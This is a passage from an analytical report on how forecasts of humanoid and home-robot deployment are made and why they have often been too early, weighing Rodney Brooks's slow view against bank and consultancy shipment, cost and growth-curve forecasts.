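The numbers are less convincing than the idea, because Brooks chose the examples and could have chosen others. Falcon 9 rockets are hardware, and their launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he himself calls a very high rate for a complex technology. AI companies' revenue in 2025 also rose faster than forecasters expected. Adoption may typically take twenty years, but it can happen faster.

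### Many conditions at once

A useful home robot needs more than a good policy. Suppose that by 2030 it needs hands that last, a low enough failure rate, a way to fall safely, a price that families will pay and a factory that can build it in volume. If each has an 80% chance of being ready, and the five are independent, the chance that all are ready is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

A forecaster who checks each condition separately will find every one of them likely, and may not notice that the whole is unlikely.

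The same reasoning shows how predicted dates can be too early even when the estimate for each part is unbiased. Suppose each of the five parts is equally likely to be finished at any moment in the next ten years, independently of the others. The middle estimate for each is five years, so a planner may announce a robot in five years. But the robot can't be finished before its slowest part. The chance that all five are finished by year *t* is (*t*/10)⁵, which is only 3% at five years and reaches 50% at 8.7 years.

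Assuming the conditions are independent is too pessimistic, because progress on one often comes with progress on the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that robotics as a whole moves fast, and that each condition has a 95% chance of being met if it does and a 65% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are met is now (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵)/2, or about 45%.

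Optimus looks like an example of this. Quartz reported production bottlenecks, leadership changes and technical problems in the same year, and Verdict adds that human-like dexterity was a major challenge. Solving only one of these problems would not have produced 5,000 useful robots. Waymo instead removed conditions by starting in a few cities, and none of the ten it had chosen by 2026 gets much snow. A company that promises a robot for one kind of warehouse has made a similar choice, and its date deserves more trust than the date for a robot that works in any home.

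### Slow hardware and eager sellers

A forecaster with a background in software can easily underestimate how long robot hardware takes to improve. A programmer can correct a mistake in a policy and test the new version the same day, but a redesigned robot hand takes months to build and test. If a team needs eight rounds of improvement, the work takes four months at two weeks a round and six years at nine months a round.

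This probably accounts for some of the delay to Optimus. If a company decides to change the hands after building nearly a thousand robots, all of those robots have the wrong hands. It accounts for very little of the delay to self-driving cars, since carmakers already knew how to build cars. Waymo bought ordinary Jaguars and added its own sensors and computers. It mostly struggled to recognize and respond to unusual situations, so robots could still be late even once the hardware is good enough.

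Sellers also have a reason to name early dates, because an early date attracts investors, engineers and customers, while the consequences of missing it come later. *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026) reports that investors valued Skild AI at $14 billion, more than 460 times the $30 million in revenue it had disclosed. They valued Figure at $39 billion before it had deployed robots at scale. Such valuations make sense only if a large market is coming soon, so a chief executive who said the market might not arrive until 2040 would have trouble raising money.

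Delivery dates slip even for companies that already have customers waiting. Dotan writes that people who had signed up to test 1X's NEO expected it in February 2026, and that 1X then told him only that it would start delivering to early customers some time that year.

Salesmanship seems to increase an existing optimism rather than be the main cause of early forecasts, because people with nothing to sell were too early as well. Simon was a professor, and most of the researchers in the 2016 survey, who were too early on laundry, were academics answering in confidence. The added incentive to sell would explain why Musk's dates have been so much bolder than the researchers'. Incentives can also encourage later forecasts. Brooks runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and it benefits if customers decide not to wait for humanoids.

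### When the promised thing changes

In 2017, "self-driving car" meant a car that drove itself to its destination without further help. The term now also covers taxis that can get help from people in a control room. Brooks says this is believed to happen every few miles, though the companies don't publish a figure. He contrasts these taxis with his own company's robots, which have no remote operators, although anyone nearby can grab one and steer it.

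The meaning of "flying car" has changed even more. The term used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly, and it now usually means an electric helicopter with several rotors that can't drive. Brooks expects the same to happen to "humanoid". He thinks successful humanoids will have wheels, a varying number of arms and often simple grippers, and people will still call them humanoids.

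Redefining what was promised usually makes a missed forecast look as if it had come true. A company that promised a robot butler by 2030, for example, could deliver a wheeled machine with a remote operator and claim success. Redefinition doesn't make the original forecast too early, but it helps explain why people keep making early forecasts, because they rarely have to admit that the last one failed.

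Calling a taxi driverless can be reasonable even if a person occasionally helps it. A passenger who wants to cross San Francisco may not care about that help. For that passenger, driverless taxis have arrived, and Brooks's strict definition makes his own forecast look more accurate than it was.

### Baxter, a product that worked and didn't spread

Rethink Robotics launched Baxter in 2012 at about $22,000. It had two arms and a screen for a face, and a worker could teach it a job by guiding an arm through the motions. Springs in its joints made it gentle enough to work beside people without a cage. Factories could buy it as a finished product, so nobody had mistaken a demonstration for a product.

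Baxter, Rethink's first robot, met several of the conditions that humanoid companies are still working on. It was cheap, fairly safe, easy to teach and unable to fall over. But the springs that made it safe also made it less precise than an ordinary factory arm, and many factory jobs need a part placed to within a fraction of a millimetre. Rethink's second robot, Sawyer, was much more precise, but it didn't arrive until 2015. The company closed in October 2018.

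Rethink had sold thousands of robots by then. Universal Robots, a Danish company that makes plain single arms for work near people, had sold about 25,000. So factories wanted robots of roughly this kind, but most customers preferred a machine with better accuracy and no face.

Baxter illustrates the problem of many conditions, because meeting four out of five was not enough. It also shows how the slow pace of hardware can make a company fail. Rethink took three years to bring out a better robot, and if Brooks is right that hardware takes more than twenty years to spread, a start-up may run out of investors' money long before its market is ready. Hype explains less of Baxter's failure, because all the attention didn't stop the robot from working, and researchers still use Rethink's robots today.

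A forecast in 2012 that robots like Baxter would be common in small factories by 2020 would have been wrong, even though Baxter was a real product with a low price and paying customers. That is much better evidence than a film, but the forecaster would also have needed to know whether customers would buy a second and third robot.

### Is this time different?

A reader commented on Brooks's August 2026 essay that adoption might now take ten years rather than fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different mistake", which everyone in his examples had made too. That dismisses the suggestion too quickly, because a run of failures is a reason to start with a low probability but can't show that the new forecast is wrong. Neural networks had several waves of hype before they worked, and someone who dismissed them in 2012 because of the earlier waves would have been badly wrong.

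There are serious reasons to think conditions have changed, and Brooks gives some of them himself. In his 2025 slides, he calls this "a golden age for robotics deployments". Smartphones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters have done the same for strong motors and batteries, and a $3 chip can now outperform the main computer of a robot from fifteen years ago. The stronger argument, which Brooks doesn't accept, is that earlier robots could do only what somebody had programmed, while current policies can attempt a new task from a spoken instruction and learn from a fleet's experience. General AI models can also control a robot arm without any robot training, which wasn't possible in Baxter's time.

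But the sales pitch is old. Brooks has a slide from 1998 that makes nearly the same argument for human-shaped robots as companies make today. His list of hype cycles includes four waves of self-driving cars, beginning in 1987, and two of humanoids. People in each wave could also point to something new.

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide which evidence should change anyone's mind:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if this time is different) / P(evidence if it isn't).

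Repeat orders from factories are stronger evidence than impressive films that this wave of robots is different from earlier ones. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that it is different. An impressive film is about 95% likely if this wave is different and 90% likely if it isn't, since every wave has produced impressive films, so seeing one raises the belief only to 21%. Suppose instead that fifty ordinary factories order more humanoids after a year of using them, and that this is 60% likely if the wave is different and 10% likely if it isn't. That would raise the belief from 20% to 60%.

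| Evidence | Did earlier waves produce it? | How much it should count |
|---|---|---|
| An impressive film | Yes, including the 2019 parcel delivery | Hardly at all |
| Billions of dollars of investment | Yes, in self-driving cars | Hardly at all |
| Thousands of robots sold | Yes, Baxter and Sawyer | A little |
| Customers without subsidies who reorder for the same kind of work | Yes for single-purpose arms, not for humanoids | A lot |
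| A company that announces a number of working sites a year ahead and meets it several years running | Waymo has begun to, with cities | A lot |
| Each new job taking less time to teach than the one before | Not for a robot with many jobs | A lot |
| Rising scores on tasks and places that outsiders choose | Nobody measured this | A lot |

Humanoid shipments reached 22,000 in half a year, far more than Rethink sold. But most of the robots went to shows, research and data collection, so these shipments belong in the third row rather than the fourth.

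The last row may be the easiest to check, because a baseline now exists. In RoboColosseum, the best policy built for robots completed between 6% and 13% of its attempts, depending on the kind of task. Researchers could repeat the test each autumn with new tasks of similar difficulty. If the completion rate were 15% in 2027, Brooks's reply to his reader would look fairly sensible. If it were 50%, with no increase in human help, that would be a result that none of the earlier waves produced.

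## How are robot deployment forecasts made, and what do they say now?

Forecasts of humanoid robot sales in 2035 range from about 700,000 to 10 million or more units, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they count different things. Nearly all of them count humanoids regardless of what the robots do, so one that dances at trade fairs counts as much as one that works in a warehouse. A pair of arms fixed to a kitchen ceiling might not count at all, even if it could cook anything. The forecasts are therefore only indirect evidence of when general-purpose robots will arrive.

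Forecasters can extend a growth curve, compare a robot's cost with a worker's wages, ask experts or a crowd, or work out what would happen if advanced AI sped up robotics. Published forecasts often combine these methods.

### What each forecast counts

In September 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for humanoid robot shipments. According to El Cronista's *El negocio de u$s 138.000 millones que ya eligió a sus acciones*, the bank expects yearly shipments to rise from 14,668 in 2025 to 890,000 in 2030 and 6.5 million in 2035. It had previously expected 256,000 in 2030 and 1.4 million in 2035.

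Morgan Stanley, another bank, forecasts 13 million humanoids in service by 2035, Interesting Engineering reports. That is twice Goldman's number, but Goldman counts only the robots sold in one year. If Goldman's shipments grow smoothly between the years it gives, companies will have sold about 19 million humanoids by the end of 2035. If each robot lasts three years, about 14 million of them will still be working, so the two forecasts roughly agree.

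*Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), from the research firm Interact Analysis, does disagree with Goldman's forecast. It predicts shipments of just over 700,000 robots in 2035. Both forecasts imply an average price of about $21,000, so they differ only in the number of robots sold.

Forecasts in dollars are harder to compare. Morgan Stanley's figure of $5 trillion for 2050 includes supply chains, repair and support as well as sales, according to Xataka's *Los robots humanoides chinos despiertan cada vez más interés*. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the German consulting firm Roland Berger, counts only manufacturers' revenue. Estimates of today's market also differ. IDC put 2025 revenue at about $440 million, according to Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026), while Barclays values the industry at between $2 billion and $3 billion, according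 to Quinn's *“Physical AI” Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035*.

Other forecasts cover a single country. NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030* gives Morgan Stanley's forecast for China, which leaves out prototypes and robots that companies keep for their own use. Laurente-Ticong's *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035* describes JPMorgan's forecast for American factories. The consulting firm Bain forecasts cost instead of the number of robots.

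| Forecaster | What it counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Humanoids shipped worldwide in a year | 890,000 in 2030; 6.5 million in 2035 |
| Omdia, as The Robot Report gives it | Humanoids shipped worldwide in a year | 2.6 million in 2035 |
| Interact Analysis | Humanoids shipped worldwide in a year | More than 700,000 in 2035 |
| Morgan Stanley | Humanoids shipped in China in a year, outside sales only | 446,000 in 2030 |
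| Morgan Stanley | Humanoids in service worldwide | 13 million by 2035; a billion by 2050 |
| FEV Consulting, as Jacobs gives it | Humanoids working worldwide | About 1 million by 2035 |
| JPMorgan | Humanoids made in the United States in a year | 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030; 1.5 million by 2035 |
| Roland Berger | Manufacturers' revenue in a year | $300 billion in 2035, or $750 billion in its optimistic case |
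| Bain | Cost of a robot's work against a person's | Robots rival or beat people on many physical tasks within five years |

Most of these forecasters have something to sell. Goldman Sachs (2024) warns that the firm may have a conflict of interest that could affect the report's objectivity. Its 2026 forecast recommended buying shares in Nvidia, which makes chips for robots, though it also recommended selling Texas Instruments, another chipmaker that might benefit. Consulting firms sell advice to companies deciding whether to invest, and a company that expects a small market needs less advice. Bain nevertheless says it is too soon for most companies to commit much capital, which is more cautious than its forecast sounds.

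### Shipment forecasts have been too low

Forecasters have tended to expect robots to gain abilities too early, but their recent forecasts of humanoid shipments have been much too low. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) predicted 1,000 shipments in 2025, and later counts were 7 to 18 times as high. Shipments passed the 10,000 forecast in Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) two years early, reaching about 13,000 in 2025 by Omdia's own count. In January 2026 Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000.

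Manufacturers can build robots before anyone knows how to make them useful, and most of the humanoids shipped so far have gone to shows, research and data collection. Someone who underestimated sales because they thought robots couldn't do much could therefore still be right about how little robots can do.

Goldman Sachs (2024) raised its forecast for 2035 fourfold, to 1.4 million, and the bank has since raised it more than fourfold again. These repeated increases are a warning sign. Forecasters who expect to raise a number next year should raise it now, so good forecasts should be about as likely to move down as up. Either the bank has been too slow to respond to evidence or it is now overreacting to a good year, and it's impossible to tell which from the revisions alone.

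Goldman Sachs has changed its view of humanoid robots' abilities less than its forecasts. It originally suggested that humanoids could be economically viable in factories between 2025 and 2028, and in consumer uses between 2030 and 2035. Its *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (June 2026) still found that humanoids fell short of people on simple tasks. Three months later, the bank had more than tripled its forecast for 2030.

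### Growth curves

The simplest method assumes that shipments grow by the same percentage every year. If they start at *N*₀ and grow by a fraction *g* each year, then after *n* years they reach

*N* = *N*₀(1 + *g*)ⁿ, so *g* = (*N*/*N*₀)^(1/*n*) − 1.

IDC's figures imply that companies shipped about 3,000 humanoids in 2024. To reach Omdia's 2.6 million in 2035, shipments would have to grow by

(2,600,000/3,000)^(1/11) − 1 = 85% a year

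for eleven years. At 38%, the rate Brooks gives for SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches, 3,000 humanoids in 2024 would become 3,000 × 1.38¹¹, or about 104,000, in 2035. That is only a twenty-fifth of Omdia's forecast, which therefore looks absurd.

But 2024 is a misleading year to start from, because shipments more than quadrupled in 2025, from 3,000 to 13,000. At 38% a year, that increase would have taken four and a half years. The table shows the same calculation from later starting points.

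| Starting point | Shipments in 2035 at 38% growth | Growth needed to reach 2.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 in 2024 | 104,000 | 85% a year |
| 13,000 in 2025 (Omdia's count) | 326,000 | 70% a year |
| 18,000 in 2025 (IDC's count) | 451,000 | 64% a year |
| 50,000 in 2026 (Counterpoint's estimate) | 908,000 | 55% a year |

Moving the start by two years makes the result almost nine times as large at the same growth rate. Omdia's forecast would still require much faster growth than Falcon 9 achieved, but it no longer looks absurd. Starting from the IFR's count of 7,000 for 2025, which excludes small humanoids, would give only 175,000.

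The 38% is also only loosely comparable to Omdia's forecast, because Brooks calculated it from the running total of launches, whereas Omdia forecasts the number of robots shipped each year. The two measures grow at the same rate only when growth has been steady for a long time.

Small errors in the starting year also matter. According to I-Connect007, the research firm Berg Insight expects shipments to grow 63.7% a year, from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040. That rate fits fifteen years of growth, but 2026 to 2040 is only fourteen, so the 16,000 may be for 2025. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 alone.

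A more serious weakness is that no product grows at a constant rate forever. Many follow an S-shaped curve, such as

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the year in which shipments reach half the ceiling. Suppose shipments start at 13,000 in 2025 and initially grow by about 70% a year. With a ceiling of 1 million robots a year, they reach 36,700 in 2027. With a ceiling of 100 million, they reach 37,600. Nobody could tell these apart, since research firms disagree by far more than that about how many robots have already shipped. By 2035, however, the first curve gives 726,000 robots and the second gives 2.6 million.

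The ceiling on humanoid shipments depends on how many jobs the robots can do well enough for someone to pay for them, and early sales are very weak evidence of that. Universities and show promoters can keep shipments growing quickly for a few years, but their demand is limited. If sales to them level off before warehouses start buying in volume, shipments will stop growing long before they reach the millions.

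### Cost against wages

Bain and Roland Berger argue that companies will buy robots once robot labour costs less than human labour. Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for an advanced humanoid priced at $20,000 to $30,000. The purchase price alone comes to $2 an hour for a $25,000 robot that works 12,500 hours, so a robot would have to last much longer for $2 to also cover installation, repairs and human help.

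A fuller estimate of the cost per hour is

*C* = (*P* + *I*)/(*LH*) + *R*/*H* + *w*/*n*.

*P* is the price of the robot, *I* is the cost of installing it, *L* is its life in years and *H* is the hours it works each year. *R* is the yearly cost of repairs, *w* is a helper's hourly wage and *n* is the number of robots each helper looks after. Electricity adds only a few cents.

Suppose a robot costs $40,000, close to Goldman's average for 2025. If the machine is a fifth of the deployment cost, as Kelkar of McKinsey estimates, installation adds another $160,000. The robot lasts three years and works two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year. Repairs cost $5,000 a year, which may be too little, since Roland Berger reports that advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use. One helper on $30 an hour looks after 15 robots. Then

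*C* = 200,000/12,000 + 5,000/4,000 + 30/15 ≈ $20 an hour.

The installation accounts for $13.33 of this and the robot itself for only $3.33. These inputs are illustrative, so the table shows what happens when one changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| None | $20 |
| The robot costs 72% less | $18 |
| Installation costs $40,000 | $10 |
| The robot works 20 hours a day, all year | $12 |
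| The robot works one shift a day | $38 |
| One helper looks after two robots | $33 |
| The robot works at half a person's speed | $40 for an hour's worth of a person's work |

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 to 166,400 yuan, the Hindustan Times reports. In this model, a fall of that size saves only $2.40 an hour, while making the robot easier to install saves four times as much. Kelkar was describing robots in general, and most of the remaining four-fifths of the cost pays for systems that protect people from fast, heavy machines. Lighter humanoids might avoid some of that cost, but they have to balance and can fall on someone, so they may need safety systems of their own.

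The model is at least in the right range. Dünya's *Goldman Sachs pazar hedefini 6 kat büyüttü*, a Turkish report from 2026, says that some companies rent out humanoids for about $30 an hour. But a rental price can be above cost, or below it if the company accepts a loss in exchange for training data.

It also helps explain why other estimates look so favourable. Interesting Engineering reports Citigroup's claim that an industrial humanoid could pay for itself in as little as 36 weeks. If the robot in the model replaced workers who cost $30 an hour, it would save $107,000 a year after repairs and help. Those savings would cover the price of the robot in 19 weeks, but covering the whole installation would take nearly two years. JPMorgan estimates that a humanoid working several shifts could save its owner about $100,000 a year. Once installation is included, the model's estimate is only $40,000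 a year for two shifts, but about $133,000 if the robot works 20 hours a day. Agility has set 20 hours a day as a target for its next Digit. Those longer hours would only help an owner with enough suitable work to fill them, and the robot might wear out sooner.

### How quickly are prices falling?

Unitree's average price fell by about 47% a year, probably in part because customers bought more small, cheap models. In a comparison of more similar machines, the Hindustan Times describes a humanoid at New York University that cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s and would now cost about $50,000, a fall of roughly 14% a year over twenty years.

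Goldman expects slower progress from here. It forecasts that the average humanoid price will fall from $41,788 in 2025 to $21,349 in 2035, or 6.5% a year, and that the most capable humanoids will still cost around $50,000. Morgan Stanley's model starts at about $200,000 and falls to $50,000 only in 2050, though many humanoids have already reached that price. An average price can be a poor guide to what a useful robot will cost, because the cheapest models are often the least capable.

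Falling prices also haven't yet brought in many industrial customers. Only about 9% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went to industrial work, even after the price had fallen by 72%. If price were the main obstacle, that share should have been larger. A Capgemini Research Institute study cited by Laurente-Ticong found that only 3% of organizations were expanding their use of humanoids across several operations or sites, and another 9% reported limited use.

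Comparing a robot's cost with wages assumes that the robot can do the job, which is the method's main weakness. If the robot can't do the job, a lower price won't make it a substitute for a worker.

### Experts and crowds

Experts can account for things a growth curve leaves out, such as a hand that keeps breaking, but they disagree widely. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could make a million Optimus robots a year by 2030, which is more than Goldman expects from all manufacturers combined. At a humanoid conference in California in late 2025, several founders tried to lower expectations. Jeff Mahler of Ambi Robotics thought humanoids might solve niche problems, and Max Goncharov of the robotics company RemBrain expected them to do "a tiny layer of tasks in factories".

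Nobody has a good way to settle such disagreements in advance. Dominik Boemer, a manager at FEV Consulting, told the Wall Street Journal that there is no clear benchmark for how much training would take a robot from folding shirts to doing several household chores. Without one, experts can't calculate when a company will have done enough training.

People in the industry told Roland Berger that robots are close to human level on tasks in controlled environments but five to ten years away in open-ended ones, which from 2026 means between 2031 and 2036. That timeline is hard to reconcile with the firm's own baseline of $300 billion in revenue in 2035. Even at the firm's highest price of $30,000, that revenue would require selling 10 million robots in one year, and most of them would have to work in controlled environments or go to buyers who didn't mind their limits.

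Averaging many opinions helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* with each other. Their average is then as good as

1/(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

independent forecasts. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.7, that is only 1.4. Robot forecasters read the same company announcements and watch the same films, so a high correlation seems likely. Twenty banks that agree may be little better than one.

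Forecasting sites such as Metaculus have some advantages over banks. They record the exact question and the date of every forecast, and the forecasters usually have no shares to sell. But each forecast applies only to the question asked. For example, Metaculus's question about the first general AI system includes only one physical task, assembling a model car, so its date is not a forecast of when robots will be deployed in homes or factories.

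Many forecasts of AGI use definitions that leave out physical work, so someone can consistently expect that kind of AGI in 2030 and useful home robots in 2045. To forecast robots from an AGI date, a forecaster would also have to estimate how long robots would take after AGI, which depends on how much advanced AI could speed up robotics.

### If AI speeds up robotics

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, has one of the shortest forecasts. He told the Hindustan Times that in less than two years, a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. He argues that AI models can already plan long tasks, so once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, it will be able to chain them into complex work.

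Some evidence supports the first part of his argument. OpenAI's Astra wasn't designed to control robots, but it taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connected it to a robot arm. In RoboColosseum, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made more progress than policies built for robots. However, most of their attempts failed, and Gajewski's argument applies only once the movements are reliable.

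AI could also do some of the research that roboticists do now. How much time this would save depends on the work it can't speed up. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose a useful home robot is ten years away, and software and design account for 60% of that time. If AI makes this part ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years. Even if AI did it instantly, building hands, wearing them out and certifying the robot would still take four years. An advocate of the fast view therefore has to believe either that hardware is a small part of the remaining work or that AI can shorten the testing too, perhaps through much better simulators.

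Robots that build robots would remove a different limit, the human labour needed to make them. Suppose making a humanoid and all its parts takes 1,000 hours of labour, and each robot works 6,000 hours a year. If every robot spent the year building others, the fleet would grow sevenfold. At that rate, a thousand robots would become 2.4 million in four years. A growth curve fitted to past sales would not predict this, because people built all of those robots.

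The calculation only works if the robots also make the parts. Roland Berger's figures put assembly, overhead, energy and labour in the supply chain at about 15% of what buyers pay for a humanoid in 2035. Robots that only did the assembly would save at most that much, and they would still need gearboxes. Interesting Engineering reports that a humanoid uses 20 to 40 harmonic reducers, a type of precision gearbox, and that China's leading maker is investing in capacity for another million a year. That is enough for 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids. At the same rate, Goldman's 890,000 humanoids in 2030 would need 18 million to 36 million reducers, unless manufacturers switch to other gearboxes. China also processes about 90% of the magnets that strong motors need.

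Goldman describes a slower version of this feedback, in which more robots collect more data, the data improves the software, and better software increases robot sales. This loop doesn't require robots to build anything, but somebody has to buy or subsidize the early ones.

Developers of powerful AI might also voluntarily limit their work over safety concerns. Goldman Sachs names this as a risk to its own forecast, according to *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* (2026). Such a slowdown would make a forecast that depends on rapid AI progress too early, even if its assumptions about robots were right.

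### Brooks's predictions to 2036

Brooks gives the clearest statement of the view that deployment will be slow in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. In March 2025, he predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" and that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be close to people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems. Both predictions run to 1 January 2036.

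In his January 2026 scorecard, he is confident that companies will still be collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing for at least ten years. He is less confident in his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach to dexterity altogether, but his forecast for 2036 could be right even if that argument is wrong.

His predictions leave room for dispute. He accepts that robot hands may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic compared with human hands, but he sets no threshold, so people might disagree about a hand that could do half of what a human hand can. His prediction about walking robots makes an exception for new mechanical systems, which optimists expect someone to invent. His 2018 forecasts are easier to check. For example, he predicted that an affordable robot that can get around almost any American home would arrive no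 earlier than 2035. He also predicted dexterous robot hands between 2030 and 2040. If "dexterous" means comparable to a human hand, his newer prediction narrows that window to the years after 2036.

The fast and slow views need different things to be true.

| Premise | Fast view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | Its progress carries over to skills that depend on touch | It helps with planning and recognition but not with touch |
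| Training data | Video, simulation and working robots supply enough | Robots need recordings of touch that hardly anyone is making |
| Hardware | AI shortens design and testing, and suppliers expand quickly | Hands, legs and factories improve at the pace of earlier machines |
| Customers | They reorganize their work around robots within a few years | They take twenty years or more to adopt a good product |

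The premises about touch matter most for what robots can do, and those about factories and customers matter most for how many there are. Capability and numbers don't have to rise together. For example, AI could solve dexterity in 2029 while a shortage of gearboxes keeps yearly production below 200,000 for several years.

Brooks expects the humanoids that sell well to have wheels and simple grippers. If warehouses bought 6.5 million such machines in 2035, Goldman's forecast would be right, and neither of Brooks's predictions would be wrong. Those sales wouldn't show whether any of the robots could cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen.
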